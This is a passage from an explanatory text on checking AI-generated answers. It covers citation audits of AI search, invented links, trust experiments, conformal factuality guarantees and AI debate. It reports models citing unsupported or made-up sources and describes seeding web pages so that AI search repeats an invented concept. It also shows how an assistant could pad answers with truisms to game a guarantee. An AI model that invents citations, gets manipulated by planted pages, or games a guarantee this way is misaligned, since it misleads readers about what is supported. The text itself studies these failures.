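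### Four tests and two scores

A citation gives readers good reason to believe a sentence only if it passes four tests. The page has to exist. It has to be the page the answer names, since a link labelled "transport authority" might lead to a blog with an old copy of the authority's table. It has to support the sentence, and it has to be reliable. A program can check that a page exists in about a second, but judging whether it is reliable may require a specialist.

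Researchers often summarise the third test in two scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual sentences that their linked pages fully support. Citation precision is the share of links that support the sentence they belong to. Suppose the assistant from the bus-lane example answers in four sentences:

| Sentence | Linked page | Does it support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial ran from March to May. | Council notice | Yes |
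| | Local newspaper | Yes |
| Journey times on route 14 fell by 12%. | Transport authority's table | Yes |
| | Press release from before the trial | No |
| Most local shopkeepers want to keep the lane. | Survey of shopkeepers in another city | No |
| The council will vote in October. | None | |

Linked pages support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five links support their sentences, so precision is 60%.

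It is easy to raise either score by lowering the other. If the assistant kept only the link to the authority's table, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 25%. If it cited ten pages for every sentence, one of them would probably support the sentence, which would help recall, but the reader would have to open all ten to find out which. Neither score measures truth, since the council may well be voting in October whether or not a link supports that claim.

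### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues carried out the largest recent audit of AI Overviews. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they sent Google 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, on subjects from sport to politics. Google produced an Overview for 13.7% of them, and for 65% of those phrased as questions. A language model split the Overviews into 98,020 claims, then compared each with the text of all the pages its Overview cited.

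| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | A director's first Oscar |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The time a ceremony should end |
| Cited pages contradict one another | 1.4% | The year a film came out |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II "orbits" the Moon, when the source describes a flyby |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | A ticket agency for a festival |

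The last three rows total 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. The failures were concentrated in some Overviews. In 42% of the Overviews, every claim had support, while in about 3%, fewer than half did.

The 11% may be too high. The software did not read social media or video pages, which Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every failed claim they could have supported, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts and school-closure notices had also changed by the time the software read them.

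However, the audit was lenient in accepting a claim if any page cited in the Overview supported it, even if the page linked beside the claim did not. A reader who clicked that link and found no support would consider the citation a failure.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an Overview's sources was largely independent of the share of its claims that were supported. Overviews that drew on respectable pages still added claims those pages did not contain, so Google could not fix the problem just by choosing better sources.

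### Harder questions about health

In the trending searches, health was the best-supported category, with support for 95% of claims. Agnoli and colleagues then tested health alone. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with physician-written marking criteria. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. Linked pages supported only an estimated 56.7% of the statements that had readable links. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no link.

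These figures give a rough citation recall of 40%. Excluding headings, conversational remarks and statements whose pages the software could not fully read leaves 17,171 statements, and linked pages supported about 6,900 of them. Even if all the unreadable pages had supported their statements, recall would have been only about 48%.

One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview's advice was to keep the child awake, which none of the linked pages recommended.

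The two audits can both be right. The trending searches were mostly about sport and entertainment, and only 74 of the resulting Overviews were about health. The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words and often described a particular person's situation, so any one page is less likely to contain the answer. Agnoli and colleagues also checked each statement only against the links cited for it, and they used different checking software.

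They had a language model mark the Overviews for accuracy and completeness against the physicians' criteria. Surprisingly, the marks had no relation to how well the links supported the statements. Overviews without links scored 40.4%, and those with links scored 39.2%. The model that wrote the Overviews may have relied mainly on what it learned in training, or the linked pages may have been out of date.

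Omissions are probably part of the explanation too. Of the accuracy points the Overviews lost, 89% were for missing content rather than errors. A reader can follow every link in an answer without discovering that it leaves out a warning sign. But where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of Overviews made one.

### Links that work and claims that don't

Earlier tools often failed the first two tests. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes an experiment by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The task should have been easy, because an ordinary Google search for any excerpt returned the original article among the first three results.

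The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, according to Search Engine Land. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links. The tools rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

Rao and colleagues measured dead links on a much larger scale. Between 5% and 18% of the links from ten models and research agents did not open. They looked up the dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found no record for 3% to 13% of all links. The model probably invented those, although the archive is incomplete and some of the pages may have existed. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that writes long research reports had the highest rate and also supplied the most links, 113 per report on average.

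This fault was easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests whether a link opens and looks it up in the archive. They let three models use it while answering, so the models could replace bad links before finishing.

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

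The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it, but nearly all of those opened in a normal browser. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but still kept proposing the same dead links afterward.

The third test is harder. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links, and checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. These are some of their results:

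| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on the last test than the versions before them. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other steps from 2 to 150, the share of its claims that were supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models with many sources start to mix up which fact came from which source.

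The software counted doubtful cases as failures. It also applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own. Some of the unsupported claims are therefore probably sentences that the link was never meant to cover, though a reader can't tell which sentences those are either.

AI companies have released newer models since then, so the ranking is dated, but the pattern still matters. Someone who only checked that each link opened a real page on the right topic would have approved most of these citations, including many that did not support their claims.

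### Software that judges support

Comparing 98,020 claims with their sources by hand is impractical, so auditors use software. One kind is an entailment model, a classifier trained to estimate how likely a page is to support a sentence. Agnoli and colleagues used one called HallOumi. The other kind is a general language model used as a judge. It receives the claim, the text of the pages, definitions of the possible verdicts and some worked examples, and it returns a verdict with the passage it relied on. Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast in this way.

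HallOumi agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. The coders found support for 67 of the 100. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67 (76%) and 3 of the 33 that the coders rejected (9%).

Agnoli and colleagues used these error rates to correct their main result. If s is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should accept about 0.76s + 0.09(1 − s) of them. It accepted 47.1%, and solving for s gives about 57%. Because the error rates come from only 100 statements, the true share could plausibly be between 45% and 69%.

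The judge used by Xu and colleagues did better, matching the human verdict on 98 of 100 claims. It was too generous on the other two. However, the human reviewers saw the same source passages that the software had picked out, so they might not have noticed if it had missed a relevant passage elsewhere.

These checkers make errors even when they work as designed, whereas Lean's kernel accepts a false theorem only if the kernel has a bug. An auditor can correct for the error rate across thousands of statements, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know about one sentence.

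A search company could run such a judge on every answer and delete the sentences that fail, which would be a kind of abstention. With HallOumi's error rates, this would remove about a quarter of the supported statements and let through about one in eleven of the unsupported ones. A better judge would make fewer errors, but software can't settle people's disagreements about what counts as support, such as whether a page reporting a fall of "up to 12%" supports "12%".

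### Who opens the links

Citations are a safeguard only if readers check them, and most readers don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a panel's browsing records and found that people very rarely clicked on the sources cited in an AI Overview. They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when an Overview was present, on 8% of visits compared with 15% without one.

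In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), chatbot users rarely checked references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with rates of only about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Users were still highly satisfied, including with systems whose references were less accurate.

Ding and colleagues tested how citations affect people's trust in a chatbot's answers. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given random links taken from other people's questions.

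Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, but they trusted answers with relevant citations most. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them, where checking meant hovering over a number to see the web address. Those who checked reported less trust, but they may have checked because they already had doubts, so this doesn't show that checking lowered trust.

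When participants looked at random citations, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that an irrelevant link no longer increases trust once someone looks at it.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people, chosen to represent American adults. The participants read real AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, immigration and vaccines. Adding reference links increased their trust in the information and their willingness to share it. The effect was the same whether the links were valid or were broken and invented. It was stronger among people with less education.

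The two experiments had different results on whether people can easily tell good links from bad ones, possibly because Ding and colleagues used links on completely unrelated subjects, which are easy to spot. In both experiments, bad links earned some trust. A company that cares only about how much people trust its answers therefore has little reason to pay for better links.

Showing the relevant passage beside the sentence might help. Interview participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested this because it would save them from searching a long page. A simple program could also confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, much as PCN compares a figure with a database. According to Onweller and colleagues, Anthropic already offers developers a tool that ties a citation to exact characters in a source document. The reader would still have to decide whether the passage supports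 the sentence and whether the surrounding text changes its meaning, but that is far less work than reading the page.

### Pages written to be cited

A planted page can pass the first three tests. It exists, it is the page the answer names, and it supports the answer's sentence, because that sentence came from it. Such a citation would count as a success in the audits of Google's Overviews.

It can be easy to get AI search tools to cite a made-up concept. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers invented a concept and posted about it on websites that these tools often cite. Four English-language tools were citing it within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

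The likely reason is that when only one page on the web mentions a concept, a search for it can return nothing else, while a planted page about vaccines has to compete with thousands of established ones. A propagandist's best targets would then be new rumours, new phrases and local disputes that few people have written about. For example, an opponent of the bus lane who published three plausible pages about "the route 14 delays" might supply most of what an assistant could find on the subject.

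AI search also draws on a wide range of sources. Of the 7,466 websites that Google's Overviews cited during the study by Xu and colleagues, more than half appeared only once in 40 days. About 30% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. This isn't necessarily bad, because the websites from outside the first page scored slightly higher for credibility, and Overviews cited social media and video platforms far less often than ordinary results did (14% of links, against 50%). But it does mean that AI search can cite websites that very few people have looked at before.

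Reports of planting on an industrial scale need the same scrutiny. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes a network of machine-made pages recommending the "best" software, which had supposedly become a major source for Perplexity's product recommendations. The article relies on two audits that two research firms published on the same day. People who looked into the firms reported that their websites were nearly identical and had been registered only the day before. These people also said they could not trace the firms' named leaders.

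The audits' figures are too weak to use. The article's citations fail the fourth test, even though the network may be real and the article may report the audits accurately. A reader had to investigate the firms to discover this, because nothing in the article showed it.

### Invented references in published reports

People who write with AI can include references it invented in documents that others rely on. Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* (June 2026) that a report by KPMG, one of the world's largest consulting firms, was full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, warned that invented citations were becoming more common.

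Rao and colleagues list similar incidents in other professions. In 2023 a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. More recently, researchers, some of them from Tsinghua University, had to withdraw a paper from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, after reviewers spotted AI-generated references.

An outsider with no expertise in consulting, law or machine learning can catch a reference that doesn't exist by searching for the title or checking the contents page of the journal that supposedly published it. A real reference that doesn't support the claim is much harder to catch, because somebody has to read it. The cases that become public are therefore probably the ones that are easy to catch, and for every invented reference there may be several real ones that nobody has compared with the text.

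A published report is easier to challenge than a search answer because everyone sees the same text. A critic can point to a page number, and the firm has to correct the report or live with the embarrassment. Google writes its Overviews on demand and can change them at any time, so a reader who finds an unsupported claim may not be able to show it to anyone else the next day. Overviews also have no public vote on their links, unlike crowd-rated notes. Xu and colleagues call for Google to publish performance targets for each subject and give independent researchers access to its data, since their own audit took a lot of engineering to capture just 40 days.

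Publishers are in a weak position too. During the study, a website could keep its pages out of Overviews only through settings that also restricted how it appeared in ordinary search. Websites that stay in lose visitors. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and they found that at least half of the cited pages depend on advertising. If that income disappears, readers will lose some of the pages they need to check an answer.

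## Statistical guarantees on the claims in an answer

Conformal factuality uses an imperfect scoring program to remove doubtful claims from an answer. It sets the cutoff score so that a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, contain no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapting conformal prediction, an older statistical technique that puts an error rate on the output of any prediction system, however it works.

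A label of "90% guaranteed" under an answer about the bus lane means that, over the long run, at least 90% of answers contain no false claims. The answer on the screen may still contain one. A resident might think the label means that each sentence has a 90% chance of being true, but the guarantee is stricter in one way, because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as a failure.

### How the filter works

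1. A language model answers a question.
2. A language model splits the answer into small, separate claims.
3. A scoring program gives each claim a score, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
4. The filter drops every claim that does not score above a fixed threshold.
5. A language model joins the remaining claims into readable prose, under instructions to add nothing.

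In Mohri and Hashimoto's most successful version, GPT-4 answered the same question five more times, and a claim scored higher the more of those answers supported it. With a threshold of 0.7, the bus-lane answer might come out like this:

| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The trial ran from March to May. | 0.94 | Kept |
| Journey times on route 14 fell by 12%. | 0.83 | Kept |
| Most local shopkeepers want to keep the lane. | 0.66 | Dropped |
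| The council will vote in October. | 0.41 | Dropped |

The filter drops true claims along with false ones whenever they score too low.

### Setting the threshold

To find the threshold, the developer collects answers to a set of calibration questions and has someone label every claim in them true or false. For each answer, r is the highest score of any false claim. If an answer's claims scored 0.9 (true), 0.7 (false), 0.5 (true) and 0.3 (false), r is 0.7, and any threshold of 0.7 or more would remove both false claims. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible r. The developer uses tiny random numbers to break any ties.

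Suppose there are n calibration answers and the developer will accept an error rate of α. The threshold q is the k-th smallest value of r, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

With 99 answers and an error rate of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest of the 99 values. The proof that this works is short.

1. A new answer has its own value of r, which nobody knows because nobody has labelled its claims. Together with the calibration answers, that makes 100 values.
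2. Assume that the 100 answers are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places from smallest to largest.
3. The new value is no greater than q exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90/100.
4. In that case every false claim in the new answer scores q or less, and the filter drops them all.

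The second step of the proof requires exchangeability, which holds if the developer drew the calibration questions at random from the same stream as the new ones. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, so even random scores would give a valid guarantee, although the filter would have to throw away nearly every claim.

The number of labelled answers limits how low an error rate a developer can promise. With 99, the lowest is 1%, and promising one failure in a thousand requires at least 999. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For any one set of 99, the true success rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 labelled answers for each kind of question and calibrated on half of them, and their results varied by about nine points.

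### Ninety per cent on average

Suppose 80% of the questions people ask a city's assistant are routine, such as when the library opens, and 20% are about contested matters, such as whether the bus lane worked.

| Questions | Share of all questions | Answers with no false claim | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 97.5% | 78% |
| Contested | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| All | 100% | | 90% |

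Of every 1,000 answers, 100 contain a false claim, so the city can truthfully advertise a 90% guarantee. But 80 of those 100 are among the 200 answers on contested matters. Someone preparing for a council meeting who asks only about such matters gets a false claim in four out of ten answers.

Real systems show the same pattern. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested a model on eight topics with a target of 80% in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. These are the shares of answers with no false claim for four of the topics:

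| Topic | One threshold for all topics | A threshold for each topic | A threshold adjusted to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| Events | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% |

The method tends to miss its target on obscure subjects. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the original method to biographies, also with a target of 80%. It reached 85% for people whose Wikipedia pages get many views and 74% for those whose pages get few. A local councillor is more likely than a prime minister to be in the second group.

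### Guarantees for each group

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group separately, so that the same proof applies within each group. Each group then needs its own labelled answers. Twenty topics with 99 answers each would need 1,980, and a group with fewer than nine could not support a 90% guarantee.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, describe a method that sets thresholds for many groups at once. They also explain that, without strong assumptions about the data, a filter could guarantee 90% for every individual question only by removing so much that its output was worthless. Rubashevskii and colleagues' method, in the last column above, adjusts the threshold using the wording of the question and doesn't need the topic as an input. It came close to the target on every topic they tested, but its proven guarantee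 covers only the overall average.

Someone has to choose the groups, and a high figure for a broad group can hide a low one for a narrower group within it. An assistant could reach 90% on transport overall but only 60% on the bus lane. A critic who suspects this can propose a new group and ask for its figures, which requires local knowledge but no statistics.

Group guarantees also change what the assistant says. In the city's case, contested questions would need a stricter threshold, so the assistant would say less about them than about other questions, even though they are the ones people most want to debate. Similarly, when Cherian and colleagues tested their filter on biographies, it kept fewer claims about people with rarely viewed pages.

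Another option is to keep more of the answer with a weaker guarantee. For GPT-3.5's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing almost everything, while a 63% guarantee allowed almost all of it to stay. Noh and colleagues object that letting the error rate vary between answers is unsuitable for fields such as medicine. But displaying the 63% would at least warn readers, whereas a blanket 90% guarantee does not warn them about the weakest answers.

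### How much of an answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto's first results were encouraging. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims, and filtering raised that to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Later tests by others were much harsher on the method. Noh and colleagues compared it with two successors on medical questions:

| Method | Claims kept at an 80% target | At 90% | At 95% |
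|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| Noh and colleagues | 71% | 50% | 30% |

Noh and colleagues combine the scores of three language models and judge the kept claims as a set, so that one badly scored claim matters less. At a 90% target, their method kept only 25% of the claims in biographies.

These shares depend heavily on the scoring program. In Cherian and colleagues' tests on medical questions, Mohri and Hashimoto's scores let the filter keep 24% of the claims at a 90% target, and a better combination of scores let it keep 39%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that a small entailment model, given a reference text, matched or beat language models at scoring claims in biographies while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

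The headline guarantee also counts empty answers as successes, because they contain no false claims. Suppose the filter removes every claim from 40 of 100 answers, and 10 of the other 60 contain a false claim. The 90% guarantee holds, but one in six non-empty answers contains a false claim. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting how many answers are non-empty and how often those are correct.

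*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system, which generates many complete answers, keeps those whose combined score is high enough, and abstains if none qualifies. On mathematics problems, the ordinary filter left very many answers incomplete once the target reached 60%, and this system did better. On biographies, however, the answers it gave were slightly more likely to contain a false claim. The model had too little information about some of the people, so the only safe choice was to abstain.

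### When the questions change

Suppose an election is coming and the share of contested questions rises from 20% to 50%. The old calibration answers are then no longer exchangeable with the new ones. The assistant is as good as before on each kind of question, but its overall success rate falls to about 79% (0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 60%).

Noh and colleagues tested a shift of this kind by calibrating mainly on easy medical questions and testing on harder ones. The target success rate was 80%, but the actual rate fell to between 65% and 77%, depending on the group. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones raised the rate to between 75% and 84%. A developer can do this only after noticing the shift and collecting some of the new questions.

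The guarantee can also fail when the model changes. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on answers from smaller models, the success rate could fall below the target, especially in mathematics.

Plausible falsehoods are a harder problem. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with errors the model might have made, and the success rate dropped sharply. Putting similar errors into the calibration data restored the success rate, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers. A rumour planted on the web could also lower the success rate if the assistant repeats it every time, because a scoring program that rewards repetition would rate it highly.

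### Claims that depend on each other

The filter scores claims one at a time, although many of them make sense only together. For example, an answer might include three claims: the bus took 25 minutes before the trial, it took 22 minutes during the trial, and so the journey became 12% shorter. If the filter drops the first, the third is still true but the reader can no longer check it. The filter can also drop a caveat, keeping "Journey times fell by 12%" but removing "the schools were on holiday during the second set of measurements". The answer is then more misleading than before, even though every remaining claim is true and the guarantee holds.

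*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first problem with a stricter standard, under which each claim must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. A language model identifies which claims depend on which others, and the filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it. On mathematics problems, this method reached 90% correctness while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

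The method needs a good map of the logical links between claims, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the true links may be unavailable in practice. In politics, people often dispute the links themselves, such as the step from the bus timings to the claim that the lane worked. The method also doesn't ensure that a claim keeps its caveats, because "journey times fell by 12%" doesn't logically depend on the dates of the school holidays.

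### Worst-case bounds

Conformal methods allow some answers to fail, while worst-case methods calculate a range that contains a network's output for every input within stated limits. The simplest worst-case method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one layer at a time.

Take a tiny network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

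h₂ = max(0, x + 1)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 2

Suppose x lies between 1 and 3.

1. At x = 1 the first neuron gives 1, and at x = 3 it gives 5, so h₁ lies in [1, 5].
2. In the same way, h₂ lies in [2, 4].
3. The lowest possible y combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂: 1 − 4 + 2 = −1. The highest combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂: 5 − 2 + 2 = 5.

The method therefore gives the range [−1, 5] for y. This range is correct but three times as wide as necessary. For these inputs the formulas simplify to y = x, so the true range is [1, 3]. The calculated range is wider because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on x. If the rule for asserting a claim were "y is at least 0", the network would meet it for all these inputs, but the calculated range would not prove it.

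The excess grows with depth. With ten copies of this network in sequence, the output still lies between 1 and 3, but the calculated range runs from −1,534 to 3,071.

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds on y. Calculating separately for x in [1, 2] and x in [2, 3] gives [0, 3] and [1, 4], so y is at least 0. But splitting each input's range in half for a network with 100 inputs produces 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than 10³⁰.

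One pass of interval arithmetic takes only about twice as much computation as running the network, so a developer could try it on a model of almost any size. But the ranges it produces are too wide to be useful unless the developers trained the network to keep them narrow. A conformal filter avoids this problem because it uses only the model's answers.

An interval covers every input within its limits and needs no calibration data, but it bounds only the model's score. A conformal guarantee is about whether claims are true according to the labels, but it holds only on average. Jülich, whose rule uses intervals to license verdicts, accepts conformal guarantees as inputs to a certificate but not as sufficient grounds for asserting or denying a claim.

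### Gaming the guarantee

An assistant can most easily meet a statistical guarantee by making safe, empty claims. Claims such as "The trial involved buses" and "People have different views about it" will rarely fail. They also raise the share of claims that survive filtering. If one of four substantial claims survives, the filter has kept 25% of the answer. Adding 16 truisms that also survive raises this to 17 claims out of 20, or 85%, but the reader learns nothing more.

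Padding does more damage under a weaker kind of guarantee, which limits the average share of false claims among those kept. *IntroConformal* (2026) provides this guarantee for systems that describe images. If an answer has one true claim and one false one, half its claims are false, but adding eight truisms lowers that share to 10% without correcting anything. Both kinds of guarantee could be displayed as "90%", so a reader needs to know whether the figure refers to answers or to claims.

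A vendor can also calibrate on routine questions, which produces a low threshold and lets more false claims through when people ask harder ones. Discarding awkward cases also lowers the threshold. If a vendor removed the nine worst of its 99 calibration answers as "badly worded", the threshold would be the 82nd smallest of the original values instead of the 90th. The vendor would still advertise a rate of 90%, but the true rate would be 82%.

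The guarantee is only as good as the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the subjective ones as acceptable. That does little harm in a biography, but in a political answer it would let through claims like "the trial was a great success". Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label thousands of medical claims by comparing them with reference answers, some of which a language model had written. In their main test on biographies, an answer could contain up to three false claims and still count as a success. They disclose all this, but people who see only a badge in an app might not be told.

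### What a challenger would need to see

A challenger would need at least three things from the developer:

- **The calibration data:** the questions and answers, their dates, how the developer chose them, and any that the developer left out.
- **The labels:** the verdict on each claim, who or what gave it, and the instructions the labellers followed.
- **The rule for splitting claims:** the program or prompt that divides an answer, with examples. A rule that keeps "times fell by 12% because of the bus lane" as one claim may lead to a different label and score than a rule that separates the fall from its cause.

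With the calibration questions, their labels and the scores, a statistician could recompute the threshold in minutes. A resident without statistical training could do some of the more important checks, such as whether the calibration questions cover local transport, or whether a labeller marked a false statement about the bus lane as true.

The guarantee is much harder to contest from outside. If a resident finds a false claim in an answer, the developer can reply that the guarantee allows one answer in ten to contain one. To challenge the rate itself, outsiders have to check many answers. Finding false claims in 20 out of 100 would be strong evidence against it, because a true error rate of 10% would produce at least that many only about once in 500 such tests. Even then, if the challengers had tested only contested questions, the developer could object that those questions were not exchangeable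 with the calibration set. The developer would be right, but would also be conceding that the guarantee does not cover the questions the challengers care about.

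## Transcripts of debates between AI systems

A statistical guarantee covers a system's answers as a group, so it can't settle an argument about any one of them. A debate between two AI systems can at least address a single answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such debates for questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

1. Two systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
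2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss.

They intended the game as a training method. They hoped that systems would learn that honesty wins by playing many times against copies of themselves, and that users would then get answers without any debate. Attaching the transcript to an answer so that the public can judge it is a different use. The experiments with human judges are relevant to both uses because they measure whether people who follow a debate reach the right answer.

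### Finding the false step

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent and an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In Irving and colleagues' example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express passport takes two weeks. The debate quickly narrows from holidays in general to the deciding question of whether the passport will arrive in time, which the traveller can check.

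A dispute about numbers shows the mechanism more exactly. Two systems, which researchers usually call Alice and Bob, disagree about how long eight buses on route 14 took during a trial. Alice says they took 22 minutes on average, 12% less than the earlier 25. Bob says the average was 24. Both have the timing records, but the judge has time to look up only one journey. Alice's average implies a total of 176 minutes, so the judge asks Alice to split that total between two groups of four journeys, and to keep splitting until one journey is left.

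| Round | Alice's figures | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Journeys 1–4: 96 minutes. Journeys 5–8: 80 minutes | Journeys 5–8 |
| 2 | Journeys 5–6: 48 minutes. Journeys 7–8: 32 minutes | Journeys 7–8 |
| 3 | Journey 7: 16 minutes. Journey 8: 16 minutes | Journey 7 |

In each round the judge only confirms that the two figures add up to the disputed total. The record shows that journey 7 took 24 minutes, so Alice loses. Hiding the missing minutes in another journey would not have helped her, because a false total has at least one false half, and Bob can keep challenging a false half until he reaches a single journey. If Alice had told the truth, any journey Bob reached would have matched its record. A thousand journeys would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers lie below a very large number.

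They also describe what debate adds in the language of complexity theory. Let H be a quick procedure that judges a finished exchange about a question q. For an ordinary certificate, such as a pair of factors, the answer is yes if some x makes H(q, x) accept. For a debate, the condition is

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until H accepts. Such conditions cover a class of problems called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger than the class with ordinary short certificates. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since it assumes perfect players and a judge who never makes a mistake.

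Software can check only part of a debate transcript, which makes it an unusual certificate. A program can confirm that the quotations match their sources and that nobody has altered the text, but a judge has to decide whether Bob's objection defeats Alice's claim. Researchers therefore have to use experiments to test whether the method is sound, counting how often people side with the false answer.

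### Experiments with hidden stories

Most early experiments gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In the usual design, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it. Researchers compare this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

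In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges answer questions about stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer exchanges in which the judge could take part, and found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

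These results apply only partly to public disputes. When the judge can't see the story, a debater can win by quoting the right passage. In an argument about vaccines or bus lanes, the evidence is often open to everyone and the difficulty is understanding it. People also come to these arguments with opinions, which they seldom have about a story they haven't read.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims, such as claims about how well cloth masks work, were true before and after hearing from the AI. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the participant could question them. In another 448, a single copy argued for a side chosen at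 random.

| Judges | Correct before debate | After debate | Correct before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Sceptics also improved with a single adviser, and the 4.7-point lead that debate had over the adviser in this group could easily be due to chance. The adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. In those sessions, only 49% of judges kept the right answer.

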